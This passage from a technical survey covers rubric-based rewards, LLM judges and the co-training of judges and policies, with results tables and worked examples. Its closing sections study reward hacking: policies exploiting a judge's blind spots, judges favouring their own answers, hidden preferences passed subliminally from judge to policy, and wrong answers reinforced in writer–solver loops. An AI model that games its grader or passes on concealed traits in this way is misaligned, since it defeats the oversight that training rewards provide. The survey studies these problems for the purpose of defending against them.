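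$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.162$$

Raising the chance of meeting the hard criterion by one percentage point adds 0.81 percentage points to this probability, while the same improvement on an easy one adds 0.18. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, both improvements would increase the expected reward equally.

Each group also has a failure clause naming a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Before training, recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the protocol-level reward by 5.8.

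The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy three times with each reward. Coverage measures how well answers meet HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness measures whether answers handle the situation correctly, using separate criteria that physicians had agreed on.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
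| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubrics, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the collapse. Combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum contributes to the problem. But this result doesn't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. A judge that gives one overall score can mark an answer down for padding or a false claim even if no criterion mentions it, and in medicine this simpler method did as well as the protocol-level rubrics. The grouping was more useful in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

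Even the best of these rewards left the policy well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The reward still adds the group scores together, so a policy can compensate for failing one group by satisfying another, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from RubricHub did better in medicine than any of these rewards. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as the protocol-level policy on HealthBench overall, but it did worse on a graduate-level science test.

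### Penalties for errors and padding

The most direct response to a known fault is to penalize it. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer gets stuck repeating itself, mixes languages, exceeds the length limit or clearly fails an essential criterion. Meeting additional criteria can't make up for such a failure. These rules suit faults that are easy to define, but nobody can list in advance every false or irrelevant statement a policy might make. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training, and some systems revise the criteria as the policy changes.

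Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalise unneeded content without listing it. They treat the ordinary rubric reward as recall, the share of wanted content that the answer includes. They then split the answer into $n$ statements and measure precision, the share that are both necessary ($N_i = 1$) and correct ($C_i = 1$):

$$\text{Prec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\, C_i$$

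To decide what is necessary, a judge matches statements to criteria. Each criterion has one point, which the statements that address it share equally, so repeating the same advice dilutes the credit. A statement is necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the judge sets. The reward combines precision with recall, and $\beta$ sets how much recall counts:

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec} + \text{Rec}}$$

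In the burn example, with $\beta = 1$ and one statement for each piece of advice, the first answer has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 1, for a reward of 0.89. The answer that recommends butter has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/4, because one of its four statements is false. Its reward is 0.86, so training would now favour the answer without the error.

Ryu and colleagues tested this with the same starting policy and medical dataset as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward to the starting model only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also included precision, the preference rate was 68.0%, and on HealthBench the rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. Rubric coverage stayed about the same. The evaluator's instructions, which were the same as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, favour short, accurate answers, so the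 test suits a method that rewards those qualities.

The judge's decisions about what is necessary are the weak point, because they agreed only moderately with those of stronger models and depend on the rubric being complete. Suppose the first burn answer also warned against bursting blisters, which is sound advice that no criterion mentions. The judge would count the warning as unnecessary, precision would fall to 2/3, and the reward would drop from 0.89 to 0.73. The warning would not have lowered the ordinary reward.

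## Ways of developing judge and policy together

Most of the judges and rubrics described so far stay the same while the policy changes. *URPO* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) calls this a "competence mismatch" and argues that it limits how good the policy can become. In co-training, developers instead update the judge during the same run as the policy.

A fixed judge could fall behind in two ways. The policy might learn which errors the judge tends to miss and make more of them. Or its answers might become so uniformly good that the judge gives them all the same score, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. Designs that update the judge differ mainly in what the judge learns from. One checks the judge's claims against Wikipedia, while another assumes that the policy's newer answers are better than its older ones.

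### A critic with an outside validator

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a fixed judge falls behind the policy. Its judge is a critic that names one probable error in an answer. In a biography of Einstein, for example, it might flag the claim that he was born in New York. A validator then checks the fact in Wikipedia. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

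An answer is fully correct only if it meets every criterion $c$ that someone could check, so its weakest point determines whether it passes. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $c$, and 0 otherwise. Training then becomes a game between the two models:

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

A good critic greatly reduces how much the validator has to check. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, and the validator only has to look up the few that the critic flags as doubtful.

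In each round, the policy writes ten biographies of each person and the critic suggests four errors in each biography. DPO then trains the policy to prefer biographies that passed the check over those that failed it, and the critic to prefer real errors over false alarms. The validator also rejects any objection to a claim that isn't in the biography, so the critic can't win by making errors up.

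RLAC raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% and used 77,000 checks. An existing method that checks every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. For code, the critic proposes test inputs, and the validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. RLAC raised the policy's average on a set of coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that used the dataset's existing tests and about 11 times as many problems reached 55.9.

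Wu and colleagues also ran RLAC with a frozen critic. The table shows the average number of facts per biography for a 4-billion-parameter policy:

| Critic | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The policy scored no worse on the main measure with the frozen critic than with the trained one, but it did so partly by stating fewer facts. With the trained critic, it stated more correct facts than it had before training.

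The critics' own success rates differed more. Late in training, only about 19% of the frozen critic's objections identified real errors, versus about 40% of the trained critic's. Any critic will find fewer errors as the policy improves, but about 18% of the facts in the final test biographies were still wrong whichever critic was used in training, so the frozen critic was by then hardly better than picking facts at random.

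The coding results show the same pattern. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. But the effect on the policy was small: it solved 92.1% of the 164 problems in one benchmark with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems.

This is fairly good evidence that a fixed critic falls behind. It is weaker evidence for continual updating, because the frozen critic was an ordinary language model never trained as a critic. A critic trained first and then frozen would have been a fairer comparison.

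The validator is essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random labels, the policy's share of correct facts after training was 60.7%, slightly lower than before training.

### An evaluator updated on the same attempts

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions that take several searches to answer, such as when the university that employed a certain professor was founded. The outside information is the correct final answer, which doesn't show which searches were useful. ARCO therefore trains a separate evaluator to score every action. The evaluator writes three criteria for the action, and a trained output layer rates the action on each from −1 to 1. The action's score, $s_t$, is the average of the three ratings. The evaluator is thus a hybrid of a generative judge and a scalar reward model.

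Both models begin by imitating larger ones. The policy learns from GPT-4o-mini's successful attempts, and the evaluator learns from criteria and scores written by GPT-5.4. After that, each batch of questions updates both models. The policy attempts the questions, the evaluator scores each action, and the policy learns to favour actions followed by high scores. The evaluator learns from the same attempts by minimising

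$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{start}}\big)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The first term pushes the scores for an attempt to add up to its outcome. The second is an anchoring penalty, which keeps the evaluator's text ($p_\phi$) close to what it wrote after the imitation stage ($p_{\text{start}}$). Without it, the evaluator might produce meaningless criteria that happened to lead to convenient scores.

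ARCO also delays the evaluator's influence. For the first few passes through the data, the policy learns only from whether its final answers are correct. The evaluator trains on the policy's attempts during this time, so it can adjust to them before its scores affect the policy's training.

The first term of the loss doesn't determine how to divide the credit among steps. If two searches led to a correct answer, scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 fit this term perfectly, but so do 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The evaluator was much better at scoring final answers than searches. Given one successful and one failed attempt, it scored the final answer higher in the successful one 82–87% of the time. For searches, where the policy most needed help, this fell to 58–65%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

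ARCO had the highest share of exactly correct answers in all six combinations of three datasets and two policies. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, or 4 to 14 of the 500 test questions. These leads are too small for any single result to be convincing, but their consistency is encouraging. An evaluator with 0.6 billion parameters worked as well as one with 4 billion, and Tian and colleagues suggest that a small evaluator may be easier to keep in step with the policy.

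The ARCO paper does not test the method with a frozen evaluator, without the delay, or without the anchoring penalty. In the closest comparison, ARCO beat an existing frozen step-by-step reward model by 1.6 to 10 points. But the two methods also train their reward models differently, so the gap can't be attributed to co-training.

### Learning to judge from checkable tasks

Open-ended prompts have no correct answer to learn from, so Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 rewards its own answers to them by comparing the answers in pairs according to a set of rubrics (Kimi K2 technical report, 2025). Its developers first used preference data to train it as a judge. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating the judge with the policy's latest answers to prompts whose results software could check. They expected this to improve its more subjective judgements too. This seems plausible, but the report includes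 no experiment that isolates the effect.

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses known answers to decide which criteria to keep. One model solves maths problems and writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A frozen verifier marks which solutions meet each criterion. A criterion affects the reward only if, across several solutions to the same problem, meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer.

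Suppose four of eight solutions are correct. If three of the correct solutions and one of the wrong ones meet a criterion, its correlation with correctness is 0.5, so it counts. If two correct and two wrong solutions meet it, the correlation is zero and it doesn't count. The model's reward for writing criteria is the share that count. Once every solution meets a criterion, it stops counting, so the model has to keep finding new ones as it improves.

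With so few solutions, the filter lets through a lot of noise. An irrelevant criterion that four of the eight solutions happen to meet would pass about 24% of the time. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless report that the model got better maths results when it was trained to write criteria than when it used criteria it wrote without this training.

### One model in both roles

Kimi K2 judges its own answers, an idea that *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) popularized. In that paper, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them according to fixed instructions. The best and worst answers became a pair for DPO, and the updated model repeated the process. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 20.4%. People supplied example answers and judgements only at the beginning, so nothing corrected the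 model's judging later. Lu and colleagues note that judging can lag behind writing in such systems, and that progress then levels off.

Their own method, URPO, keeps correcting the judge. It trains one model with GRPO on batches that mix three kinds of data:

- For maths and coding problems, software checks the model's answers.
- For preference data, the model scores several existing answers, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the correct one.
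- For open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers and then reads and scores all of them together. These scores are the rewards.

The reward for ranking is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the answers in pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the model orders two of three pairs correctly, it earns $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. Training leaves out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps, so the model has some practice judging before it has to rely on its own scores.

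The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table compares URPO with GRPO with rewards from a separate, frozen generative judge. The last column gives RewardBench accuracy, which in the second row is the separate judge's.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Maths average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| GRPO with separate judge | 42.2 | 32.7 | 83.6 |
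| URPO | 44.8 | 35.7 | – |
| URPO without open-ended prompts | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| URPO without maths and coding | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| URPO without preference data | – | – | 62.4 |

The full version of URPO beat the policy trained with a separate judge on both chat and maths. But URPO did almost as well at maths when it never judged its own open-ended answers, so self-judging explains little of the maths gain, which probably came from training on preference data and maths together. Self-judging may have mattered more for chat, though the policy trained with the separate judge also wasn't trained on the preference data.

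The abstract cites 85.2% accuracy on RewardBench as evidence that URPO produces a better judge than separate training. That figure comes from the version without self-judging, which was poor at chat. The version without maths and coding, which did judge its own answers, scored 84.7%, still slightly higher than the separate judge.

The importance of preference data is clearer, since without it the model's accuracy as a judge was only 62.4%, little better than before training. The two most accurate versions both combined preference data with maths and coding, which offers some support for Kimi K2's approach.

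DeepSeek (2026) adopted the same basic design for DeepSeek-V4. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself serves as the judge, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. This replaced the scalar reward models usually used for such tasks. DeepSeek says the shared model scores more robustly and needed only a small, varied set of human annotations, but gives no figures for either claim. The effect would be hard to see in the released model, because DeepSeek used this method to train more than ten specialist models and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

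### A trained rubric writer with a frozen judge

EvoLM, from Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, uses no human labels or known answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes both the answers and the rubrics. A much smaller Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, applies the rubrics and never changes. Any improvement in the reward must therefore come from better rubrics. Training alternates between the two roles:

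1. The model writes a rubric for each prompt.
2. It writes eight answers to the prompt.
3. The frozen judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to the rubric.
4. GRPO updates the model to favour the answers with higher scores. The system stores the answers along with the step at which the model wrote them.
5. After 50 such updates, training switches to the rubrics. The model writes a new answer to a prompt, and the system retrieves an answer from 20 to 100 steps earlier. It treats the new answer as the better one.
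6. The model writes several different rubrics for this prompt.
7. The frozen judge scores both answers according to each rubric. A rubric earns more when it gives the new answer a larger lead.
8. GRPO updates the model to favour the rubrics with higher rewards. After 50 of these updates, the loop returns to step 1.

The reward in step 7 is

$$r = 0.7\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) + 0.3\,f$$

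where $f$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. If a valid rubric leads to scores of 0.8 for the new answer and 0.5 for the old one, it earns 0.51. If both answers score 0.8, it earns only 0.3. The format term turned out to be necessary. Without it, the share of valid rubrics fell from more than 85% to 23%.

Training made the rubrics more specific. In one maths example, most of the weight went to a criterion that contained the expected answer, a maximum area of 144, so the small judge only had to look for that number. This makes judging easier, but the rubric writer now has to solve the problem, and if it gets the answer wrong, the judge will reward that wrong answer.

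After 500 updates, EvoLM's policy averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks. The policy averaged 66.7% when trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 67.5% with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B, both applied by the same small judge. Training with a scalar reward model gave the lowest average, 59.7%, although that model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 86.4%, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics and judge.

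Most of the average lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from a single coding benchmark, which accounts for 2.3 of the 2.6 points. The policy scored 86.2% on it, compared with 58.7% with GPT-4.1's rubrics. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark of the 12, the policy did better with GPT-4.1's rubrics (45.5% compared with 42.2%).

To measure the benefit of alternating, Li and colleagues also trained the rubric writer first and then froze it while they trained the policy. In this version the policy hasn't started changing when the rubric writer is trained, so older answers can't serve as the losing half of a pair. They used two other kinds of pair instead. In one, the model predicts the question from an answer, then answers the predicted question, and the new answer loses to the original. In the other, an answer written with access to a rubric beats one written without it.

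| Source of the pairs | Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed question | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Rubric in view | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Older answers | – | 69.3 |
| All three | – | 67.8 |

The paper reports a gain of one point by comparing 69.3 with 68.3, but with the same source of pairs, alternating gained only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Even that gain may be chance, since using all three sources together produced a worse policy than using any one of them alone. When a 4-billion-parameter judge replaced the 1.7-billion-parameter one, the result fell to 66.5, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge it was 69.0.

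### Updating the rubrics when scores stop differing

When Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced EvoLM's training in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, updating the rubrics on a fixed schedule did not stop the scores from becoming uninformative. All eight answers to a prompt received the same score for 32% of prompts at step 200, 27–29% between steps 400 and 800, and 44% at step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the policy's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

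Their method, RACE, has the same two roles and the same small frozen judge, but it handles each group of answers according to how much the scores and the answers differ. If the scores differ enough, the group is used to train the policy. If the scores are nearly equal and the answers are alike, RACE skips the group. If the scores are nearly equal but the answers vary, RACE attributes the small difference in scores to the rubric, leaves the group out of policy training, and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the rubric writer.

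Rubric training starts when too many groups have high scores with little spread, and it stops when the rubrics' rewards level off. In practice, the policy trained for an average of 27 steps at a time in the first half of the run and 21 in the second. Rubric phases stayed close to a target of 12 steps. The reward for a new rubric is

$$r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

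where $m$ is the lead that the rubric gives the first saved answer over the second, and $m_{\text{old}}$ is its lead under the old rubric. If the answers originally scored 0.80 and 0.78, a new lead of 0.04 earns a reward of 0.8.

RACE's weak point is that it chooses the winning answer using scores from the old rubric, which it has just classed as a failure. When those scores are tied, a fixed rule picks the winner regardless of quality. The rubric writer then learns to justify preferring an answer that may be no better.

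RACE averaged 73.0% on eight of EvoLM's benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM. But the scores listed for EvoLM and the other rival methods are identical to those in the EvoLM paper, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the tests again. The eight benchmarks also exclude AlpacaEval and the coding benchmark on which EvoLM had its largest lead. The comparisons between versions of RACE are more informative:

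| Version of RACE | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0 |
| Thresholds fixed from the start | 72.1 |
| Rubric writer trained on random examples | 71.4 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 |
| Policy trained on all groups | 70.8 |

Leaving uninformative groups out of policy training helped most, adding 2.2 points. Exact ties give GRPO no training signal anyway, so the benefit probably comes from dropping near-ties, which could also help with a fixed judge. Choosing when to switch added about 1.7 points. With RACE, a substantial share of prompts still had equal scores, 24.5% on average, though this share did not rise over time.

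### Comparing the designs

The systems differ in how much outside information reaches the judge, how often it changes and which parts stay fixed. The last column shows what happened when researchers froze the part that normally learns.

| System | Outside information | When the judge or rubric writer changes | What stays frozen | Result of freezing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAC | Wikipedia or program output | Every round | Validator | Critic found fewer errors, policy slightly worse |
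| ARCO | Known answers, plus GPT-5.4's scores at the start | Every batch | Starting copies used for the penalties | Not tested |
| Kimi K2 | Preference data and checkable tasks | Throughout reinforcement learning | Some of the rubrics | Not reported |
| Sheng and colleagues | Known answers | Throughout training | Verifier that applies the criteria | Lower maths scores |
| URPO | Preference data and known answers | Every step | Nothing | Worse with a separate frozen judge, but the training data also differed |
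| DeepSeek-V4 | A small set of human annotations | Together with the policy | Not specified | Not reported |
| EvoLM | None | 50 of every 100 steps | Small judge | 0.3 to 0.6 points lower |
| RACE | None | When scores stop differing | Small judge | Not tested |

Updating more often is not clearly better. EvoLM scored 67.9 when it switched roles every 2 steps, 69.3 when it switched every 50 and 68.7 when it switched every 100. RACE's results suggest timing matters more than frequency, since random phase lengths did no better than fixed ones.

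Sharing parameters between the roles made no difference in EvoLM, where two separate models also reached 69.3, so the main benefit of a shared model is lower memory use. ARCO's evaluator also worked about as well when it came from a different model family than the policy.

Researchers have done much less testing of which components to freeze. EvoLM and RACE keep the judge fixed so that only the rubrics can change the reward, but neither study tested training the judge as well. A frozen judge also keeps its weaknesses for the whole run, including any that a well-written rubric can't correct.

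The case for co-training depends on comparisons with a good frozen judge, and only EvoLM comes close to making one. Its frozen rubric writer did almost as well as the one that kept learning. Li and colleagues also froze the finished rubric writer and used it to train two other policies. These scored 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than with GPT-4.1's rubrics, although the rubric writer had never seen their answers. Good rubrics may therefore not need to follow one policy very closely, at least over 500 updates.

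RLAC's critic has a harder task because it must find the current policy's particular mistakes. Those change as the policy learns, so a fixed critic should become outdated sooner. A judge trained on the policy's own answers also did better in the RLLM experiments, but it stayed frozen once policy training began. A developer could get some of the same benefit by retraining the judge between runs on recent answers with trusted labels.

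## How errors spread when judge and policy shape each other

A policy can exploit the errors of a fixed judge but can't add to them. In co-trained systems, the judge may also learn from the policy's answers, so it can pick up an error from them and then reward the policy for making it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that judges and policies that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. Errors can spread in several ways, and a fix for one may not work for another.

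### From a teacher's labels to the judge

If a judge inherits its teacher's mistakes, as may have happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the two models agree on those answers, so comparing them won't reveal the mistakes. Labels from people or software checks can expose them. A second teacher from another model family is cheaper, but it helps only where the two teachers make different mistakes.

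The teacher may also have shaped the policy, since developers often fine-tune a policy on a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can overrate a model that learned from the judge's own answers or those of a related model. The paper defines the effect by comparison with an equally capable judge with no such connection. Developers can make the same comparison by having an unrelated judge score some of the policy's answers.

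### Judges that favour their own answers

Judges also tend to overrate answers they wrote themselves. A judge's own answer may really be better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tests for bias by comparing the judge's scores with gold judgements of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a panel of outside judges instead, and reports that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

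Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on criteria that software can check. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of failures passed, judge's own answers}}{\text{share of failures passed, unrelated models' answers}}$$

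A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5's ratio makes its self-preference look worse than it is. GPT-5 judged 97% of these criteria correctly, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, which would make the denominator small and the ratio large. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

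On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced but did not remove the bias on the simple instructions. Some judges underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports that on one chat benchmark, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high, relative to other judges.

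Self-preference may do less harm in GRPO than these figures suggest. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so an equal bonus for each cancels out. The bias matters more when a preference pair contains one answer from the policy and one from another model, or when the bonus is larger for answers most typical of the policy. It also matters in the final evaluation, where an evaluator related to the policy may overstate the policy's progress.

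### From the judge to the policy

A judge's rewards can pass on traits unrelated to the answers it is judging. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model continue number sequences. The judge was a second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal. For each prompt, the winning sequence was the one whose probability this instruction raised most, and the losing sequence was the one whose probability it raised least. Training on these pairs made the first model more likely to name that animal as its favourite, although the pairs contained only numbers. The effect was weak for pandas and clearer for cats and lions. A second round of training strengthened it in some cases.

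Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with GRPO. Their policies had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. The reward was the probability that a judge favouring a particular animal assigned to each list. Kim and Choi paired every run with one whose judge favoured a different animal and compared the two policies after 80 steps. In 17 of 48 settings, the policies' preferences had clearly shifted towards their own judges' animals. The shifts were small. They typically changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by several percent and rarely changed the policies' answers.

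The judge could also pass on less benign preferences. When its instructions stated a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the policy had shifted in that direction by step 80 in four of twelve settings and in the opposite direction in two. These judges wrote no verdicts, so it's unclear how much of this would happen with an ordinary generative judge.

Inspecting the policy's answers wouldn't catch this kind of transfer, because the lists look harmless. A different judge might prevent it. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any single setting when the judge came from another model family, or when it was a larger, 8-billion-parameter model. Those judges still favoured some lists because of their animal, but not the lists that would have influenced this particular policy.

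Changing the judge is less effective against wrong answers that look right, such as those of Zhou's policies, which judges from other model families also accepted. Having the judge write down its own answer before assessing the policy's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Only telling it to recompute the solution left the share at 71.9%. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. Used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds.

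Committing to an answer before grading only helps if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge solved 93% of these school maths problems, but on programming tasks, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. A judge can't use this method on essays, which have no single answer.

### From the policy's answers back to the judge

A judge can fall behind an improving policy, so *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) recommends updating the judge on the policy's recent answers. But if the old judge labels those answers, its mistakes become training data for the next judge. *J-Zero* (2026), which also retrains its judge as the policy improves, therefore requires labels that do not depend on the judge's own scores.

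In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how errors circulate between a question writer and a solver. The writer produces questions and answers from source documents, and the solver trains on them. The solver also acts as a judge, because the writer's reward depends on how many of the solver's five attempts at a question match the writer's answer. The reward is highest when one attempt matches and zero when none or all do, which is meant to favour hard but solvable questions.

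Suppose the writer misreads a document and records a wrong answer to a question. At first the solver never gives that answer, so the writer earns no reward for the question. After training on the mistake, the solver sometimes repeats it on new questions from the same document. Those questions now look hard but solvable, so the writer earns a reward for them.

GPT-6 Astra checked the saved answers against the documents. In the first round, the writer and solver agreed on the same wrong answer in less than 0.5% of comparisons. By the third round, this rate had risen to 6.1% with 4-billion-parameter models and 8.8% with 9-billion-parameter models. Checking each question with six extra attempts by the same model reduced these rates only to 5.7% and 7.2%.

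A better remedy was to split the documents in half and train a separate solver on each half. Each solver then judged only questions from the half it had not trained on. Shared wrong answers fell to 3.0% and 3.7%. The main solver's average score on search benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 48.8% at the smaller size and from 42.8% to 51.2% at the larger.

Chen and colleagues also compared evaluators on one fixed set of questions. A separate solver trained on the same documents as the writer agreed with the writer's wrong answers 6.4% and 8.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% and 0.1% for a solver that had never trained on them. A separate judge therefore offers little protection if it learns from the same faulty labels.

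### Between roles that share parameters

When one model both answers and judges, training for one role changes the parameters that the other role uses. This can cause problems even if every label is correct. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) studied this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote short Python programs. Unit tests supplied the reward, so the results reflect interference between tasks rather than a judge's mistakes.

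One run used only GRPO on 311 training problems. The other added a second phase after each round of GRPO, in which the model learned from its own programs to choose the better of two and to repair failing ones. Repair had twenty times the weight of comparison. Both phases updated the same adapter, a small set of added parameters amounting to about 1% of the model. The researchers then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that neither run had trained on:

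| Model | Training problems passed | HumanEval passed | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 79.6% | – |
| GRPO only, round 5 | 67.2% | 79.6% | 0.0024 |
| With comparison and repair, round 5 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 0.0822 |
| With comparison and repair, round 6 | 69.6% | 77.4% | 0.0957 |

The second model passed more training problems as its HumanEval score fell below the starting model's. By round 5 it had moved about 34 times as far from the starting model as the GRPO-only run, despite a stronger KL penalty. Its programs shrank from an average of 185 tokens in the first round to 86 in the last. It got no better at repair, fixing 3 of 36 failing programs at the end compared with 4 of 34 before training.

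The study is very small, with one run per method, and the drop on HumanEval is about four problems. The 69.6% pass rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the GRPO-only run was ahead after five rounds and a server failure kept it from completing a sixth. The KL difference is too large to dismiss in the same way, but the second run also made more updates, which may explain part of it.

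In shorter trials, giving the extra tasks less weight and strengthening the KL penalty seemed to slow the drift. Batjargal and Tomuro proposed separate adapters for the two roles but did not test them. Sharing parameters made no difference in EvoLM, perhaps because writing a rubric differs less from writing an answer than choosing between "A" and "B" differs from writing a program.

### How a small bias grows over several rounds

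A simple model shows how quickly a judge's error can spread. The KL-regularised objective has a known optimum, in which the probability of each answer is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose a share $f$ of the policy's answers contain some flaw, and the judge wrongly adds a bonus $b$ to their reward. If flawed and sound answers otherwise earn the same reward, one round of training changes the share to $f'$, where

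$$\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \frac{f}{1-f}\,\exp(b/\beta)$$

With a bonus of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.05$, one round multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If 5% of answers have the flaw at the start, 28% have it after one round (the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.39). If the next round starts from this policy and measures the KL penalty from it, the odds rise by the same factor again.

The table compares this with three alternatives. Outside labels might halve the judge's bonus after each round, and developers might restart every round from the original policy instead of the latest one.

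| Judge's bonus | Each round starts from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 | Latest policy | 28% | 74% | 96% |
| Halves after each round | Latest policy | 28% | 51% | 64% |
| Stays at 0.1 | Original policy | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Halves after each round | Original policy | 28% | 13% | 8% |

Correcting the judge slows the spread but doesn't undo it. Even a small remaining bonus makes the flaw more common, and if the bonus kept halving forever, the share would approach 74%. A perfectly corrected judge would neither reward nor penalise the flaw, so the share would only stay where it was. Getting back to 5% from the latest policy would require the judge to penalise the flaw by as much in total as it had rewarded it. Restarting from the original policy discards the accumulated effect, so each correction to the judge shows up in the next policy.

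The model assumes that every round reaches the optimum. Real training may not, so the flaw could spread more slowly. If the flaw also makes answers worse in ways the judge detects, the net bonus is smaller, and if it is negative, the flaw dies out. The bonus would grow if the judge learned from the policy's answers to treat the flaw as a sign of quality. The figures also don't apply directly to GRPO, because it rescales the rewards.

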